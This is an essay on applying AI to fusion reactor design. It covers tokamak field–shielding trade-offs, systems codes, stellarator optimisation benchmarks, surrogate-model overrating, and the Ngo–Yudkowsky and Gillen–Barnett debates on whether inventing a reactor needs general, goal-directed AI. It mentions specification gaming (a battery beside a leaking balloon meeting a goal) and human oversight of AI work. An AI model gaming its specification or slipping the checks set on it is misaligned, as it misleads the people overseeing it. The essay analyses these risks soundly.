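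In an online debate about building a stellarator with AI, the proposer would choose the stellarator over a laser himself, then give AI systems bounded jobs such as designing the power substation, fitting it into a building of given dimensions, and redoing both when the specifications change. Other systems would make the superconducting wire, wind the magnets and machine their casings. A separate, tested system with automatic review would handle orders for parts. In his view, engineering is largely repetitive work in which one number determines another, so software that passes each change on to everything it affects would save an enormous amount of labour.

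His critic replied that every building has its own requirements. Sensitive electronics next door might need protection from the substation, so the walls need metal screening. The site may get heavy snow, which calls for a steep roof. The building needs room for the magnet cooling pipes, and lorries cannot reach one side because the fuel plant is already there. People on a building site discover such things, talk to one another and change the specifications as they go. A machine also could not safely copy a finished prototype. It might reproduce cables twice as thick as necessary, which the builders had used only because the right grade was out of stock.

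The critic still thought the scheme might become fairly competent with time, provided that people kept correcting it. The two disagreed more about how much labour would be left for people. If people keep a share s of the work, and machines do the rest for nothing, the labour falls by a factor of

saving = 1 / s

The debate was about a thousandfold reduction in human work, which would leave people only 0.1 percent of it. In a project that now takes 10,000 person-years, people would have ten person-years to choose a concept, write the specifications and check the results. The critic thought that choosing among the fusion concepts alone would take more than 0.1 percent of the work, and he was probably right. But a tenfold reduction would also be a huge gain for a fusion company, and it would leave people a tenth of the work.

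Writing the specifications can also be hard. In a related discussion, the machine's goal was to design a device that takes in water and gives out helium and electricity. A critic pointed out that a battery beside a leaking helium balloon would meet that specification. People can add limits on radiation, toxic chemicals, waste heat and magnetic interference, but then they are doing the thinking that requires knowledge of the world outside the reactor. The reply was to make the jobs smaller and have people check each one. To keep the checkers alert, another system could occasionally add an obviously sabotaged design to the queue, as airports do when they show screeners a fake gun.

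### Ten percent more magnetic field

Checking each job separately works only if the jobs are fairly independent, and in a tokamak many of them are not. The strength of the magnetic field is a good test. Physicists compare the pressure of a plasma with the pressure of the field that holds it, and call the ratio beta. Magnetic pressure grows with the square of the field B, so at a fixed beta the plasma pressure does too. At the temperatures of a power plant, the fusion power in each cubic metre grows roughly with the square of the plasma pressure. Therefore

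fusion power density ∝ beta² × B⁴

Since 1.1⁴ is 1.46, a field 10 percent stronger gives about 46 percent more fusion power from the same volume.

One way to get the stronger field is to move the magnets closer to the plasma. The field in a tokamak is strongest at the coils in the hole of the ring and weakens in proportion to the distance from the machine's central axis. At the centre of the plasma it is

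B = B_coil × (R − a − b) / R

where B_coil is the field at the coils, R is the distance from the axis to the centre of the plasma, a is half the plasma's width, and b is the thickness of everything between the plasma and the coils, mainly the blanket and the shield. Take a machine with R = 6 metres, a = 2 metres and b = 1.2 metres. Cutting b by 28 centimetres raises the field in the plasma by exactly 10 percent, with no change to the magnets.

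Those 28 centimetres were protecting the magnets. Suppose the neutron flux falls by a factor of ten for every 20 centimetres of material, a reasonable round figure. Removing 28 centimetres then lets through 25 times as many neutrons. The plasma is also producing 46 percent more of them, so the coils receive about 37 times the original dose. Magnets that would have lasted 40 years reach their lifetime dose in 13 months.

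The plant's tritium balance also worsens. With 46 percent more power, a one-gigawatt plant burns 82 kilograms of tritium a year instead of 56. If the original blanket bred 1.10 tritium nuclei for each one burned and the thinner blanket breeds 0.97, a yearly surplus of 5.6 kilograms becomes a shortfall of about 2.5 kilograms, which the owner would have to buy from the world's small stock.

The wall facing the plasma wears out sooner too. A wall that used to last five years would now last about three and a half, and the plant earns nothing while it is being replaced. The operators would also normally have to raise the plasma current along with the field to keep the plasma stable at the same beta, and a larger current does more damage in a disruption.

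A designer could keep the thick blanket and buy stronger magnets instead, but the forces on the coils grow with the square of the field, so 10 percent more field means 21 percent more force. The extra steel needed to resist that force also takes up space. A specialist who knows only one part can't tell which option is best.

### What the joining layer has to know

There is a well-known way to settle such conflicts with simple software, and it is the best reply to the doubt about joining. The coils, the shield and the blanket compete for the same few metres between the axis and the plasma. Let fᵢ(xᵢ) be the yearly cost of part i, less any income it brings in, when it receives a thickness xᵢ. The aim is to minimise the sum of these costs without using more than the total space X. A coordinating program sets a price λ for each centimetre, and every specialised system then minimises

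fᵢ(xᵢ) + λxᵢ

on its own. If the requests add up to more than X, the program raises the price. If space is left over, it lowers the price. When each part's costs change smoothly, and each extra centimetre helps it less than the one before, this procedure finds the best division. The coordinator only adds up requests and adjusts a number, so it needs no physics at all.

But someone has to know which quantities need a penalty. The coordinator needs one for neutrons as well as for space here, because a stronger field also sends more neutrons into the shield. Other links are easier to miss. Some blankets use a flowing mixture of lead and lithium, and a magnetic field resists the motion of liquid metal. In pipes with conducting walls, the drag grows roughly with the square of the field, so the pumps in this example would need about 21 percent more pressure. If the blanket system received the field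 as a fixed number, it would never report the extra pressure to the coordinator.

Prices also work poorly when the best design arranges the parts differently. Designers of very compact tokamaks sometimes give up breeding tritium on the inner side of the ring, fill that space with shielding, and make up the tritium on the outer side. A program that adjusts the thickness of the inner breeding blanket a centimetre at a time may never find this design, because a very thin blanket is worse than either a thick one or none. The program would have to consider removing the blanket as a separate option, and someone would have to think of including it.

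### Systems codes

Fusion engineers already have narrow programs, called systems codes, for combining the parts of a plant into one design. A widely used one, PROCESS from the UK Atomic Energy Authority, models a whole plant with simplified equations for the plasma, magnets, blanket, power conversion and cost. The user chooses which quantities may vary, such as the machine's size, magnetic field and plasma density, and sets limits on others, such as the stress in the coils. An optimiser then looks for a consistent design that minimises a chosen quantity, such as the machine's size or the cost of its electricity.

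A code like this can easily handle the trade-off between magnetic field and shielding, because it varies both together and rejects any design whose magnets receive too many neutrons. One run usually takes seconds or minutes, so engineers can compare thousands of designs. Nobody would call such a program generally intelligent, yet it makes trade-offs across more disciplines than most human engineers could follow. The case for specialised systems is strong where people have already written down how the parts of a plant affect each other.

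Systems codes are fast because they simplify. A systems code usually represents tritium breeding with a rough formula or a minimum blanket thickness, which engineers take from separate, much slower neutron simulations. It estimates how well the plasma retains heat by using a formula fitted to past experiments, which may not apply to a plasma that mostly heats itself. Its cost figures are extrapolated from machines that nobody has built in quantity. As with surrogate models, engineers have to recheck the best plant designs with detailed codes, and they correct the formulas when the results disagree.

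The user also has to choose the type of machine, the coolant and the breeding material before the run begins. Engineers can run the code once for each combination and compare the results, or a simple program could do it. That program could not evaluate a combination for which nobody has written the equations. It also would not detect that a crane cannot lift out a worn section of the blanket, unless an engineer had already expressed that requirement as a minimum gap between the coils.

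## The case that inventing a reactor takes general intelligence

A systems code can combine only the parts for which somebody has written equations. People had to invent the tokamak, the breeding blanket and the superconducting magnet before any program could adjust them, and those people had general intelligence. Some AI researchers think that a system able to invent a cheap reactor would probably have it too, because the abilities that make a mind good at inventing machines also make it good at most other things.

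A much-discussed version of the argument comes from a September 2021 online debate about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. The participants were Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who has long been pessimistic about this. They discussed whether an AI system could be good only at designing microscopic machines, without also being superhuman at understanding and manipulating people. The same question applies almost unchanged to fusion reactors.

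Yudkowsky was describing AI systems that could do engineering well beyond human ability, because he thought nothing less would prevent a catastrophe. Human engineers are already designing fusion plants, so an AI system that helped them find a cheaper design could be much weaker than those.

### From handaxes to nuclear power

The argument starts from the premise that hard invention is a search through an enormous number of possible plans for one of the few that would work. Yudkowsky describes this as looking for an input that gets a high score after passing through a "result function". For a reactor, the input is a design, the result is what happens when somebody builds it, and the score might be how cheap its electricity is.

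This is a fair description of invention, but a large search doesn't by itself require general intelligence. A coil described by 100 numbers, each with ten possible settings, has 10¹⁰⁰ possible shapes. A narrow optimiser can still find a good one by improving the design in small steps, because similar coils usually get similar scores. The search gets much harder when nobody can list the options or calculate the score, because somebody then has to think of the options and work out how to judge them.

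The next premise is that different fields draw on the same skills. The human brain has regions for vision and movement but, as Yudkowsky puts it, no "Car Design Cortex", and people design cars anyway. Evolution selected our ancestors for skill at chipping flint handaxes and outwitting one another. The resulting brains can also prove theorems and build nuclear power plants, though neither ability helped our ancestors leave more descendants.

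Yudkowsky concludes from this that training an AI system for deep scientific ability will tend to give it general ability as well. In his analogy, a system that has learned to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones, whether or not its makers wanted that, because the skill doesn't depend on the car's colour. He thinks that science, engineering and manipulating people have far more in common than they appear to.

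His explanation for why training would work this way is that a hard problem contains many subproblems, and one set of methods that works on all of them is easier to find than a separate solution to each. Suppose a project involves m kinds of subproblem. Finding a separate solution costs s for each kind. A shared method costs g to find, plus a smaller amount a to adapt it to each kind. The shared method is cheaper when

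m > g / (s − a)

With illustrative values of g = 50, s = 10 and a = 2, a general system is the better choice once there are at least seven kinds of subproblem. A program that only shapes coils may face fewer than that, but one that has to deal with plasma, neutrons, magnets, pumps, cranes, costs and unforeseen problems would probably face seven or more. So the argument is stronger for plant design than for component design, which fits the fact that so many useful narrow tools exist for components.

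The formula does not show how widely the shared method applies. A method that helps with both pumps and magnets could be very useful throughout engineering and still not help in a negotiation.

### Ngo's case for scientists without ambitions

Ngo accepted much of this. He told Filan, in *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), that it probably does become very hard to keep a system's abilities apart at the highest levels of intelligence. He doubted that this is true near the human level, or even noticeably above it. He expected AI systems to become far better than people at understanding the world and doing research before they became as good as people at pursuing large goals over long periods.

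One of his reasons is that humans are a poor guide to which abilities are easy. Evolution prepared us well for gathering resources, moving into new territory and fighting, but hardly at all for mathematical research. Matching Einstein at science should therefore be easier for a machine than matching the most effective humans at gaining power. Yudkowsky agreed that this was broadly true, but said that people overestimate the gap because they don't know what the two abilities have in common.

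Ngo replied that ignorance can also lead to the opposite mistake, because people who don't know how two abilities work tend to lump them together. Yudkowsky agreed and gave the example of someone who knows nothing about eyes, ears and the brain regions that process their signals, and who is therefore too quick to assume that any mind that can see can also hear.

A system's abilities also depend on what its training rewards. Ngo imagined an AI system trained on experiments that last a few hours or days. It might be superb at finding patterns in the data but lose track of what it was doing after a week or a month, because its training never rewarded long-term memory. A fusion company could use such a system to analyse each day's plasma shots and leave the five-year plan to people.

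Yudkowsky doubted that such limits would hold reliably. He recalled that the language model Transformer-XL, trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or pieces of words), could handle about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by a tenfold increase. But the same increase would let a system trained on week-long projects manage one lasting more than two months, so a company that relied on this limit would have to keep measuring it.

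Ngo also pointed to GPT-3, then the leading language model, which could do a range of reasoning tasks while showing little sign of pursuing goals. That evidence is weaker now, because AI companies have since trained language models to work as agents, which choose and carry out long series of steps. The companies did this deliberately, so these models don't refute Ngo, but they do show that developers can quickly turn a model that answers questions into one that acts.

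Ngo was talking about any system short of world-destroying intelligence and agency, including general systems that only answer questions. When Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, used the term "narrow AI" in his summary of the debate, Ngo asked him to change it, according to the published exchange between Shah and Yudkowsky. Ngo's position separates scientific ability from ambition. It gives much less support to the idea that a system could be a great reactor designer while knowing only about reactors.

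### What human brains can show

Yudkowsky's argument relies heavily on the history of the human brain. That history shows that a general mind can do science, but it is weak evidence that only a general mind can. Evolution never selected people for proving theorems, so anyone who proved one had to use abilities that had evolved for other purposes. That would be true whether or not a specialised theorem-prover is possible.

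Toolmaking and social life shaped human brains, yet people went from flint tools to nuclear reactors with very little further evolution. The skills these tasks share must therefore apply widely. This is good evidence that a general learner is an effective route to invention, and perhaps an efficient one.

Humans also had a reason to evolve general intelligence, which Ngo called the genomic bottleneck. A parent's knowledge doesn't pass to a child through DNA, so every child has to learn about the world afresh. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of information, while an adult brain has something like 100 trillion connections, so the genome can't specify each one. It has to build a brain that can learn, and the ability to learn almost any way of life also lets people learn plasma physics.

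A neural network has no such bottleneck. Training adjusts its connections directly, and engineers can copy the finished network exactly, so it can keep a vast store of specialised knowledge without relearning it. Yudkowsky agreed that the bottleneck was one reason human intelligence is general. The size of the genome may not be the real limit, since much of it seems to do nothing useful, but every useful stretch of DNA needs natural selection to protect it from mutations, which also limits how much knowledge a genome can store. Either way, evolution had to favour learning over stored knowledge more than a company training a reactor designer has to.

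Yudkowsky also took animals as a hint that specialised abilities reach their limits early. Beavers build dams using such abilities, and one could imagine a system designing advanced machines the same way, but no animal has ever smelted iron to make itself better claws, however useful they would be. He acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect, since no animal plays chess either, yet narrow programs play it better than any human. Ngo added that some things, such as wheels, are hard to evolve but easy to engineer, and that people can fill the gaps in what a less general system can do.

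### How far a skill spreads

Skill at driving red cars carries over to blue cars because color is irrelevant to driving. Most pairs of tasks in a fusion project differ in ways that matter much more, so skill at one does not inevitably spread to the other. A network trained entirely on plasma simulations has no information about suppliers, regulators or welders, not even that they exist. It therefore could not work out a supplier's likely price, however good its search methods became.

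Yudkowsky's claim allows for this. He said that a system which had only driven red cars would need very little change to drive a blue one. Drexler's distinction between competence and learning matters here, because an AI that designs reactors could be useless outside fusion today and still become competent at many other jobs after a month of training.

Ngo suggested predicting how far a system's abilities would spread during training by comparing the extra reward it gets from starting to model humans with the extra reward it gets from becoming a better engineer. If the reward comes from a plasma simulator, modelling humans adds no reward. Yudkowsky replied that our ancestors weren't rewarded for building nuclear power plants either. But the ancestors who got better at making handaxes and scheming lived among other people and physical objects, and learned about both every day. The reply therefore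 shows that an ability can grow without being rewarded itself, but not that it can grow without relevant experience.

Researchers could test this by training networks on fusion simulators alone, making them steadily better at harder design problems, and measuring at each stage how quickly they learn an unrelated task. If the networks that were better at design learned the unrelated task much faster, that would support Yudkowsky. If they learned it no faster, his conclusion would apply mainly to systems that train on broad material from the start.

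Language models are evidence against the view of Yudkowsky's earlier opponent, the economist Robin Hanson, that AI systems would need separate training in each field. But they can't settle whether depth in one field alone would have made a model as broad, because their breadth came from text about nearly everything.

### Theorems, data and experiments

Yudkowsky did not think skill at every kind of intellectual work would carry over equally to other kinds. He thought a system might prove the ABC conjecture, a famous and arguably unsolved problem about whole numbers, by memorising a huge number of fairly shallow proof patterns and searching very deeply, without understanding mathematics as people do. He wasn't sure this would work, but it was consistent with his view of intelligence.

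He and Ngo identified three reasons why science is harder to do this way. People have to judge scientific results, whereas a computer can check a formal proof. Scientists have to form hypotheses about the real world, which proving theorems doesn't require. They often also have to search for an experiment whose results would differ depending on which hypothesis is true. Yudkowsky considered analysing data from a particle collider an intermediate case, provided the system neither built nor ran the collider.

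Fusion research includes all these kinds of work. Shaping a coil resembles theorem-proving, because a program can score each design. Fitting a formula for heat loss to the records of old tokamaks resembles the collider case. The case for general ability is strongest for active science, such as deciding which test would best reveal why a new blanket material is cracking. To choose that test, the designer needs to think of possible causes, including ones that nobody has put into a simulator.

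Ngo thought these differences were matters of degree and that a system could have a little of the ability to reason about its effects on the world. Yudkowsky thought the amount mattered less than the machinery needed to have any of it. He said that asking the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine would be asking for nearly as much as asking for a hundred million. The first dose needs almost all of the science. The comparison works for a technology that depends on one long chain of discoveries, but much of reactor engineering can be done in smaller pieces, and half of an improved plant design can be useful.

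### Systems that aim only at a score

A system can have a good deal of general ability without being very goal-directed, or the reverse, though the dialogue tends to treat the two as a pair. An optimiser that shapes coils searches hard and effectively to improve a number that a simulator calculates, but its methods contain nothing about the factory, the engineers or the electricity market. The coil affects the world only because people decide to build it. A system rewarded for outputs that score well may therefore never aim at any effect in the world.

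Ngo pressed this point with a hypothetical planner that, given a description of a situation and a goal, only writes out a plan for getting from one to the other. He thought this was different from a system that is trying to achieve something itself. Yudkowsky accepted that one could describe such a planner and that it might be somewhat less dangerous. But if someone gives it the real world as its "hypothetical" situation, its plans become plans for the real world, with no change inside the system.

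He summed up his objection by comparing a planner that isn't directed at outcomes to "nonwet water". A plan is a path to an outcome, so anything that reliably produces good plans is choosing them for their outcomes. This is convincing for plans that depend on many parts of the world. To write a good ten-year plan for a fusion company, for example, a system would need to understand competitors, investors and staff. The argument is less convincing for coil design. Only electromagnetism links a coil's shape to its magnetic field, so a system can choose the best shape by the field it produces without knowing anything outside the simulator.

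The search therefore requires more or less generality depending on what has to happen between the system's output and the result it is rewarded for. A narrow system is better suited to component design, and a general one to the later stages of a project. Engineers have some control over how much generality is needed, because they choose which result to reward.

### Obstacles that nobody foresaw

Gillen and Barnett make the argument more systematically in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* (2024). They consider AI systems that could do science on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Such a task has a huge space of possible actions, and people can describe the result they want but not the steps to reach it. The obstacles are also new and varied.

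They argue from this description that the system has to be directed at outcomes. Nobody can give it a list of instructions, because nobody knows the steps. It can't have memorised a response to each obstacle either, because there are too many possible obstacles. If 20 different things can each go wrong or not, there are just over a million combinations. If a project meets only 1,000 of them, preparing a response to every combination takes about a thousand times as much work as dealing with each one when it arises. The system therefore needs to recognise which actions lead towards the goal, and to work out new ones as it goes.

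Gillen and Barnett define a goal of this kind by a property of probabilities:

P(success | final state, actions) = P(success | final state)

Some goals concern only outcomes, so anyone who knows how things ended up can judge success without knowing what actions were taken. "Build a plant that sells electricity at a competitive price" is such a goal. "Record every change to the design" is a constraint on the actions themselves, and knowing the finished plant's cost wouldn't reveal whether the engineers had obeyed it. Gillen and Barnett expect real systems to have both, and to solve problems mainly by pursuing outcomes. They claim only that the system would behave roughly as if it were pursuing outcomes, well enough to complete hard tasks.

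One of their examples is a system with the goal "build a fusion rocket". It would have to handle a great many subtasks by having an idea, building a model to test what it doesn't know, and refining the design. They argue that if it could do all of those, it could probably do another of similar difficulty without being trained for it.

The system would also have to learn as it worked. Scientists on the Manhattan Project invented Monte Carlo methods, which use random sampling to do calculations too complicated to do directly, so no earlier training could have included them. Discoveries also build on one another. Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how nerves carry signals after learning that some squid have nerve fibres thick enough to take an electrode. Someone listing in advance the skills needed to study nerves would be unlikely to start with squid anatomy.

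Gillen and Barnett think that having a human supervisor decide what the system learns next would slow it down badly, because the supervisor would have to understand both the problem and the gaps in the system's abilities. If the supervisor just approves whatever the system asks to learn, the system is choosing for itself. They add that solving one bottleneck in a complex project only exposes the next, so speeding the project up dramatically requires a system that can handle nearly every kind of bottleneck.

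That last step is the one that requires generality, and it depends on how much people want to speed up the work. For AI safety research, Gillen and Barnett envision a thirtyfold speed-up, which would leave people only about 3 percent of the work. A fusion company could settle for much less, and Gillen and Barnett accept that a human in the loop is fine for some tasks. Fusion experiments are also slow. Engineers have plenty of time to decide what their software should learn next while a steel sample spends two years in a neutron beam.

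Their requirements also apply to a group of people or systems that does the whole job together. The Manhattan Project as a whole pursued an outcome and overcame obstacles that nobody had foreseen, which no one person in it could have done. A team of people with narrow tools has the necessary flexibility because the people supply it. If the argument is right, a collection of narrow systems could not invent a reactor from beginning to end with nobody to help when something unexpected happens.

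### Soares on plans that hold together

Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's who moderated the 2021 conversation, doubted that people could get decisive results from systems that rely on large numbers of shallow patterns. In his notes on the dialogue, he argued that a detailed plan works only if its parts don't undo one another. Someone who trades five oranges for two apples, and then the two apples for four oranges, has lost an orange. A reactor designer that thins the shield to strengthen the magnetic field, and later weakens the field to make room for more shield, wastes money in the same way. Soares compared a good plan to a laser, whose light waves are all in step.

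He thought that the pattern-based AI of 2021 could not produce such plans for large undertakings, and he expected a fairly sharp change when later systems could. Applied to Drexler's collection of services, the objection is that the plan will fail unless one of the services can keep all of it consistent, and that such a service looks a lot like the general system the collection was supposed to replace.

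Simple rules, such as a shared penalty for each centimetre of space used, can do much to keep a design coherent, which weakens the objection. The objection still holds for any consequence that nobody has thought to assign a penalty.

Shah disagreed with him about the sharp change. He agreed that ambitious plans need reasoning about consequences, but expected AI systems to develop it gradually, as their rules of thumb became less shallow. He also wished there had been more debate about whether narrow AI could do the research in question, since much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky depended on that. Soares admitted that GPT-3 had surprised him with how much shallow patterns could achieve, and Yudkowsky, in a later conversation with Ngo, called it some evidence for a rival to his own view. If Shah is right, narrow systems would take over more and more of a designer's work, becoming less narrow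 as they did so, and there would be no single point at which invention began to need general intelligence.

### What invention requires and what training tends to produce

People in this debate often confuse two claims. One is that invention requires generality, so no narrow system could invent a cheap reactor. The other is that training a system to invent tends to produce generality, so the first successful inventor will probably be general even if a narrow one is possible. Suppose that, of every 1,000 networks able to invent a reactor, 990 were general and ten were narrow. Invention would not require generality, but anyone who trained a network until it could invent a reactor would very likely get a general one.

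A single narrow AI system that can invent would disprove the claim that invention requires general intelligence, but it would be only weak evidence against the claim that training tends to produce general intelligence. Finding many general systems that can invent would not prove that a narrow one is impossible.

Yudkowsky made the weaker claim. When Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI system "will need to be able to" search in a general way, he objected that "Very very little is universally necessary". Asked whether a system could be good only at designing microscopic machines, he answered, "Perhaps, but not by default". He thought somebody with a textbook from a century in the future could build a superintelligence that believed 2 + 2 = 5. But he was pessimistic about what people would manage to build first, with the methods they had and little time to improve them.

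Gillen and Barnett say that many of their claims concern what is likely given how companies train AI, not what is possible in principle. Yet they also call goal-directed behaviour a necessary consequence of being able to do hard tasks, and say that novel science necessarily requires learning. These stronger claims are plausible for a system that works alone on a project full of surprises, but they don't apply to a tool that does one part of the project under engineers' direction.

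Whether a company ends up with a general system by default also depends on where it starts. Ngo pointed out to Filan that training one network as a whole tends to be more efficient than getting many separate systems to work together, because training shapes all the parts to fit one another. A company that starts with a general-purpose language model has a general system from the first day, even if the reactor doesn't need one, while a company that trains a small network on its own simulations is much more likely to keep it narrow. If a general-purpose model designs the first cheap reactor, the reason may be that such a model was already on sale.

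## What specialised systems have done in reactor design and plasma control

Many fusion researchers have trained small neural networks on their own simulations, and much of this work is on stellarators. A stellarator's performance depends heavily on the shape of its magnetic field, and a computer can estimate much of that performance from the shape alone. Choosing the shape should therefore be the part of reactor design that is easiest to set up as a search in which a program scores each candidate.

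### From a plasma shape to a set of coils

Designers usually begin with the plasma and leave the coils until later. They describe the plasma's outer surface with two sums of waves, where R is the distance from the machine's central axis and Z is the height:

R = Σ Rₘₙ cos(mθ − nNφ)

Z = Σ Zₘₙ sin(mθ − nNφ)

The angle φ runs the long way round the ring and θ the short way. N is the number of identical sections that make up the ring. If R₀₀, R₁₀ and Z₁₀ are the only nonzero terms, and R₁₀ equals Z₁₀, the surface is a plain doughnut. Further terms stretch the cross-section, bend it and rotate it along the ring. If m and n go no higher than 4 and the overall size is fixed, the designer has 80 numbers to vary.

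A physics code then works out the magnetic field inside that surface. The plasma's pressure pushes outwards, and the magnetic force has to balance it at every point:

(∇ × B) × B / μ₀ = ∇p

Here B is the magnetic field, p is the pressure and μ₀ is a physical constant. VMEC, a program from the 1980s that most stellarator designers still use, solves this equation in seconds. It assumes that the field lines lie on smooth surfaces nested like the layers of an onion.

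The computer can now score the field. Much of the score concerns whether particles stay in. Every slice of a tokamak looks the same, and this symmetry stops particles from drifting steadily outwards. A stellarator's twisted shape has no such symmetry. In the early 1980s, however, the American physicist Allen Boozer showed that in suitable coordinates the drift depends on the strength of the field and not on its direction. If the strength alone is symmetric, particles behave as though the whole machine were. Physicists call this quasisymmetry. To measure it, the program splits the field strength on a surface into a symmetric part and a remainder, and compares their sizes:

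J = √(∫ B²_remainder dS / ∫ B²_symmetric dS)

A perfectly quasisymmetric field has J = 0. *Diffusion for Fusion* (Padidar, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats any J below 1 percent as satisfactory. The score usually also covers how far the field lines twist, how stable the plasma is, and the aspect ratio, which is the radius of the ring divided by the radius of the plasma. A low aspect ratio fits more plasma into a smaller machine.

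Next, an optimiser adjusts the 80 numbers to improve the score. The simplest way to find a good direction is to change each number slightly in turn, which takes 81 runs of the physics code. If each run takes ten seconds, one step of the search takes 13.5 minutes on a single machine. Designers shorten this by running the code on many processors at once, or by using newer codes that directly calculate how the score changes with each number.

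Only then do most designers look for coils. Ideally the coils' field runs along the plasma's surface without crossing it anywhere, so the optimiser tries to reduce

∫ (B · n)² dS

where n points straight out of the surface. Very different sets of coils can produce nearly the same field, and most of them are impractical to build. The designer therefore adds penalties for coils that are too long, too sharply bent or too close to one another.

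Once all this is in place, an optimiser from an ordinary mathematics library can search for a design. People did the thinking beforehand. They decided to build a stellarator, realised that the strength of the field should be made symmetric, and chose the penalties. Leaving out a penalty can make a design expensive to build. Wendelstein 7-X, the large German stellarator, needed coils accurate to millimetres. The American stellarator NCSX was so hard to manufacture that it ran over budget and behind schedule, and its funders cancelled it before it was finished.

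### Three problems from Proxima Fusion

Proxima Fusion, a German company that plans to build stellarator power plants, has turned part of this work into a public competition. Cadena, Merlo and colleagues (2025) published about 158,000 plasma shapes and three design problems with fixed scoring rules in *ConStellaration*. The shapes are designed to have a property related to quasisymmetry, in which lines of equal field strength close on themselves the short way round the ring. Such a plasma carries almost no net current, so it avoids disruptions.

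The easiest problem, which is purely geometric, is to find the least stretched cross-section within certain limits. Another is to find a field that simple coils can produce. The hardest is to find designs that are compact, have simple coils, and meet limits on stability and turbulence.

None of the problems includes actual coils. The scoring program estimates how simple the coils could be by measuring the distance over which the magnetic field changes appreciably. If that distance is long, the coils can stand further from the plasma and need fewer tight bends. The rules also use quick geometric estimates instead of full stability and turbulence calculations, and every field is calculated as if the plasma had no pressure.

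Even with these simplifications, the problems are hard. Cadena and colleagues tried three standard optimisers on the two problems with a single objective. Two found no acceptable design in about 40 hours on four processors. The third found one for each problem, in 18 and 34 hours, but it ran on 96 processors, so this isn't a fair comparison of the methods. Its designs scored 0.97 out of 1 on the geometric problem and 0.43 on the one about simple coils.

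On the hardest problem the optimiser produced four designs:

| Aspect ratio | Coil simplicity (higher is simpler) | Largest breach of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.0 | 10 percent |
| 7.9 | 5.6 | 0.1 percent |
| 10.0 | 8.5 | none |
| 11.9 | 11.1 | 0.2 percent |

A plant designer would have to pick a row. Going from an aspect ratio of 7.9 to 11.9 doubles the coil score but makes the machine more slender, so it needs a larger ring for the same width of plasma. The right choice depends on the price of magnets, buildings and maintenance, which the score doesn't include. The optimiser usefully shows the options, and an engineer with a cost model, or a systems code, could then choose among them.

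### Generating a stellarator in one go

A search has to start again for each new set of requirements. Padidar and colleagues tried to avoid this with a diffusion model, the type of network used in many image generators. They took the outer plasma surfaces of more than 300,000 stellarators from a public database. Each surface was described by 661 numbers, which they compressed to 50. During training, they added random noise to these 50 numbers in up to 200 steps, and the network learned to remove it. To generate a new design, the network starts from pure noise and removes it step by step, guided by four requested properties: the twist of the field lines, the aspect ratio, the number of identical sections and the type of quasisymmetry.

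This system is narrow, since its network learned only from stellarator shapes and can output nothing else. Yet it produced plausible designs for combinations of properties that were absent from its training data. For eight such combinations, the deviation from quasisymmetry was below 10 percent, and in some cases below the 1 percent target. When the requested properties came from the training data, the twist of the field lines was within 12 percent of the requested value about three-quarters of the time.

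Padidar and colleagues excluded from these figures every design for which VMEC returned no solution, which was 57 percent of those generated from familiar requests. Some of the excluded designs may be good, because VMEC has trouble with strongly shaped surfaces and also failed on 41 percent of the training data. But nobody can rely on a design until some code has calculated its field.

A deviation of several percent is also too large for a finished machine. The network is more promising as a source of starting points for a conventional optimiser to improve. That would still save much of the computing time, since generating a shape takes far less work than searching for one.

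### The best-looking of a thousand designs

Quasisymmetry takes little compute to calculate, but other measures of performance require slow simulations, so designers replace those simulations with faster approximations called surrogates. An optimiser tends to pick designs whose performance the surrogate overestimates.

Suppose an engineer has 1,000 candidate designs whose true scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The surrogate's errors are independent of the true scores and also have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each predicted score is the sum of a true score and an error, so the predictions have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normally distributed values lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best-looking design therefore has a predicted score of about

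3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58

True scores and errors vary equally, so on average each contributes half of the winning design's predicted score. The design's true score is about 2.29, and the surrogate overestimates it by the same amount. This error comes from selecting the design with the highest predicted score. The surrogate has no bias across the full set of 1,000, so testing it on randomly chosen designs would not reveal the problem.

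With a standard deviation of s for the errors and 1 for the true scores, the expected overrating is

3.24 × s² / √(1 + s²)

Halving the errors, to s = 0.5, reduces the overrating from 2.29 to 0.72. A better surrogate therefore helps more than one might expect.

Checking with the slow code helps too. Suppose the engineer runs it on the 20 best-looking designs and keeps the one with the highest slow-code score. If the slow code is accurate, that design's true score averages about 3.1. Running the slow code on all 1,000 designs would raise the average to 3.24, so checking only 20 gets most of the benefit with 2 percent of the computing.

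A larger search makes the overrating worse. With a million candidates instead of 1,000, the winner would be overrated by about 3.4, but its true score would also be about 3.4, so the larger search would still find a better design. This assumes that the surrogate's errors are equally large everywhere. A real optimiser can move into regions far from the training data, where the errors grow, and can keep raising the predicted score while the true score falls.

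### Losing the fast ions

One test of a reactor design is how well it confines the fast helium nuclei that heat the plasma. If too many escape, they damage the wall and the plasma cools. To estimate the losses, a program simulates the paths of thousands of these "fast ions" through the magnetic field over a tenth of a second. A good design loses no more than about 10 percent of them.

Tracing the ions takes about 15 minutes per design, including calculating the magnetic field. Because the ions' paths are chaotic, the result is noisy and hard to optimise. Designers therefore usually optimise a measure that is quicker to compute, such as quasisymmetry, and trace the ions only once the design is finished. Padidar, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative modeling for fusion*, traced ions in about 180,000 designs, using some 25,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and published the results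 so that others can train surrogate models on them.

They trained their own surrogate and had an optimiser search for designs with low predicted losses. They kept only designs that the surrogate predicted would lose less than 10 percent of their fast ions, then checked them by properly tracing the ions. The traced losses were below 10 percent in 52.6 percent of the 97 designs without plasma pressure and 37.6 percent of the 109 designs with pressure.

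Poor average accuracy is probably not the main cause, because another network in the same work predicts losses on ordinary test designs with a median error below two percentage points. The networks differ, so the comparison is loose, but it is consistent with the arithmetic above, in which selection turns harmless errors into large ones. The surrogate was still well worth using. Only 10.8 percent of randomly drawn test designs met the limit at the same machine size and field strength, and the optimiser's designs were three to five times as likely to meet it.

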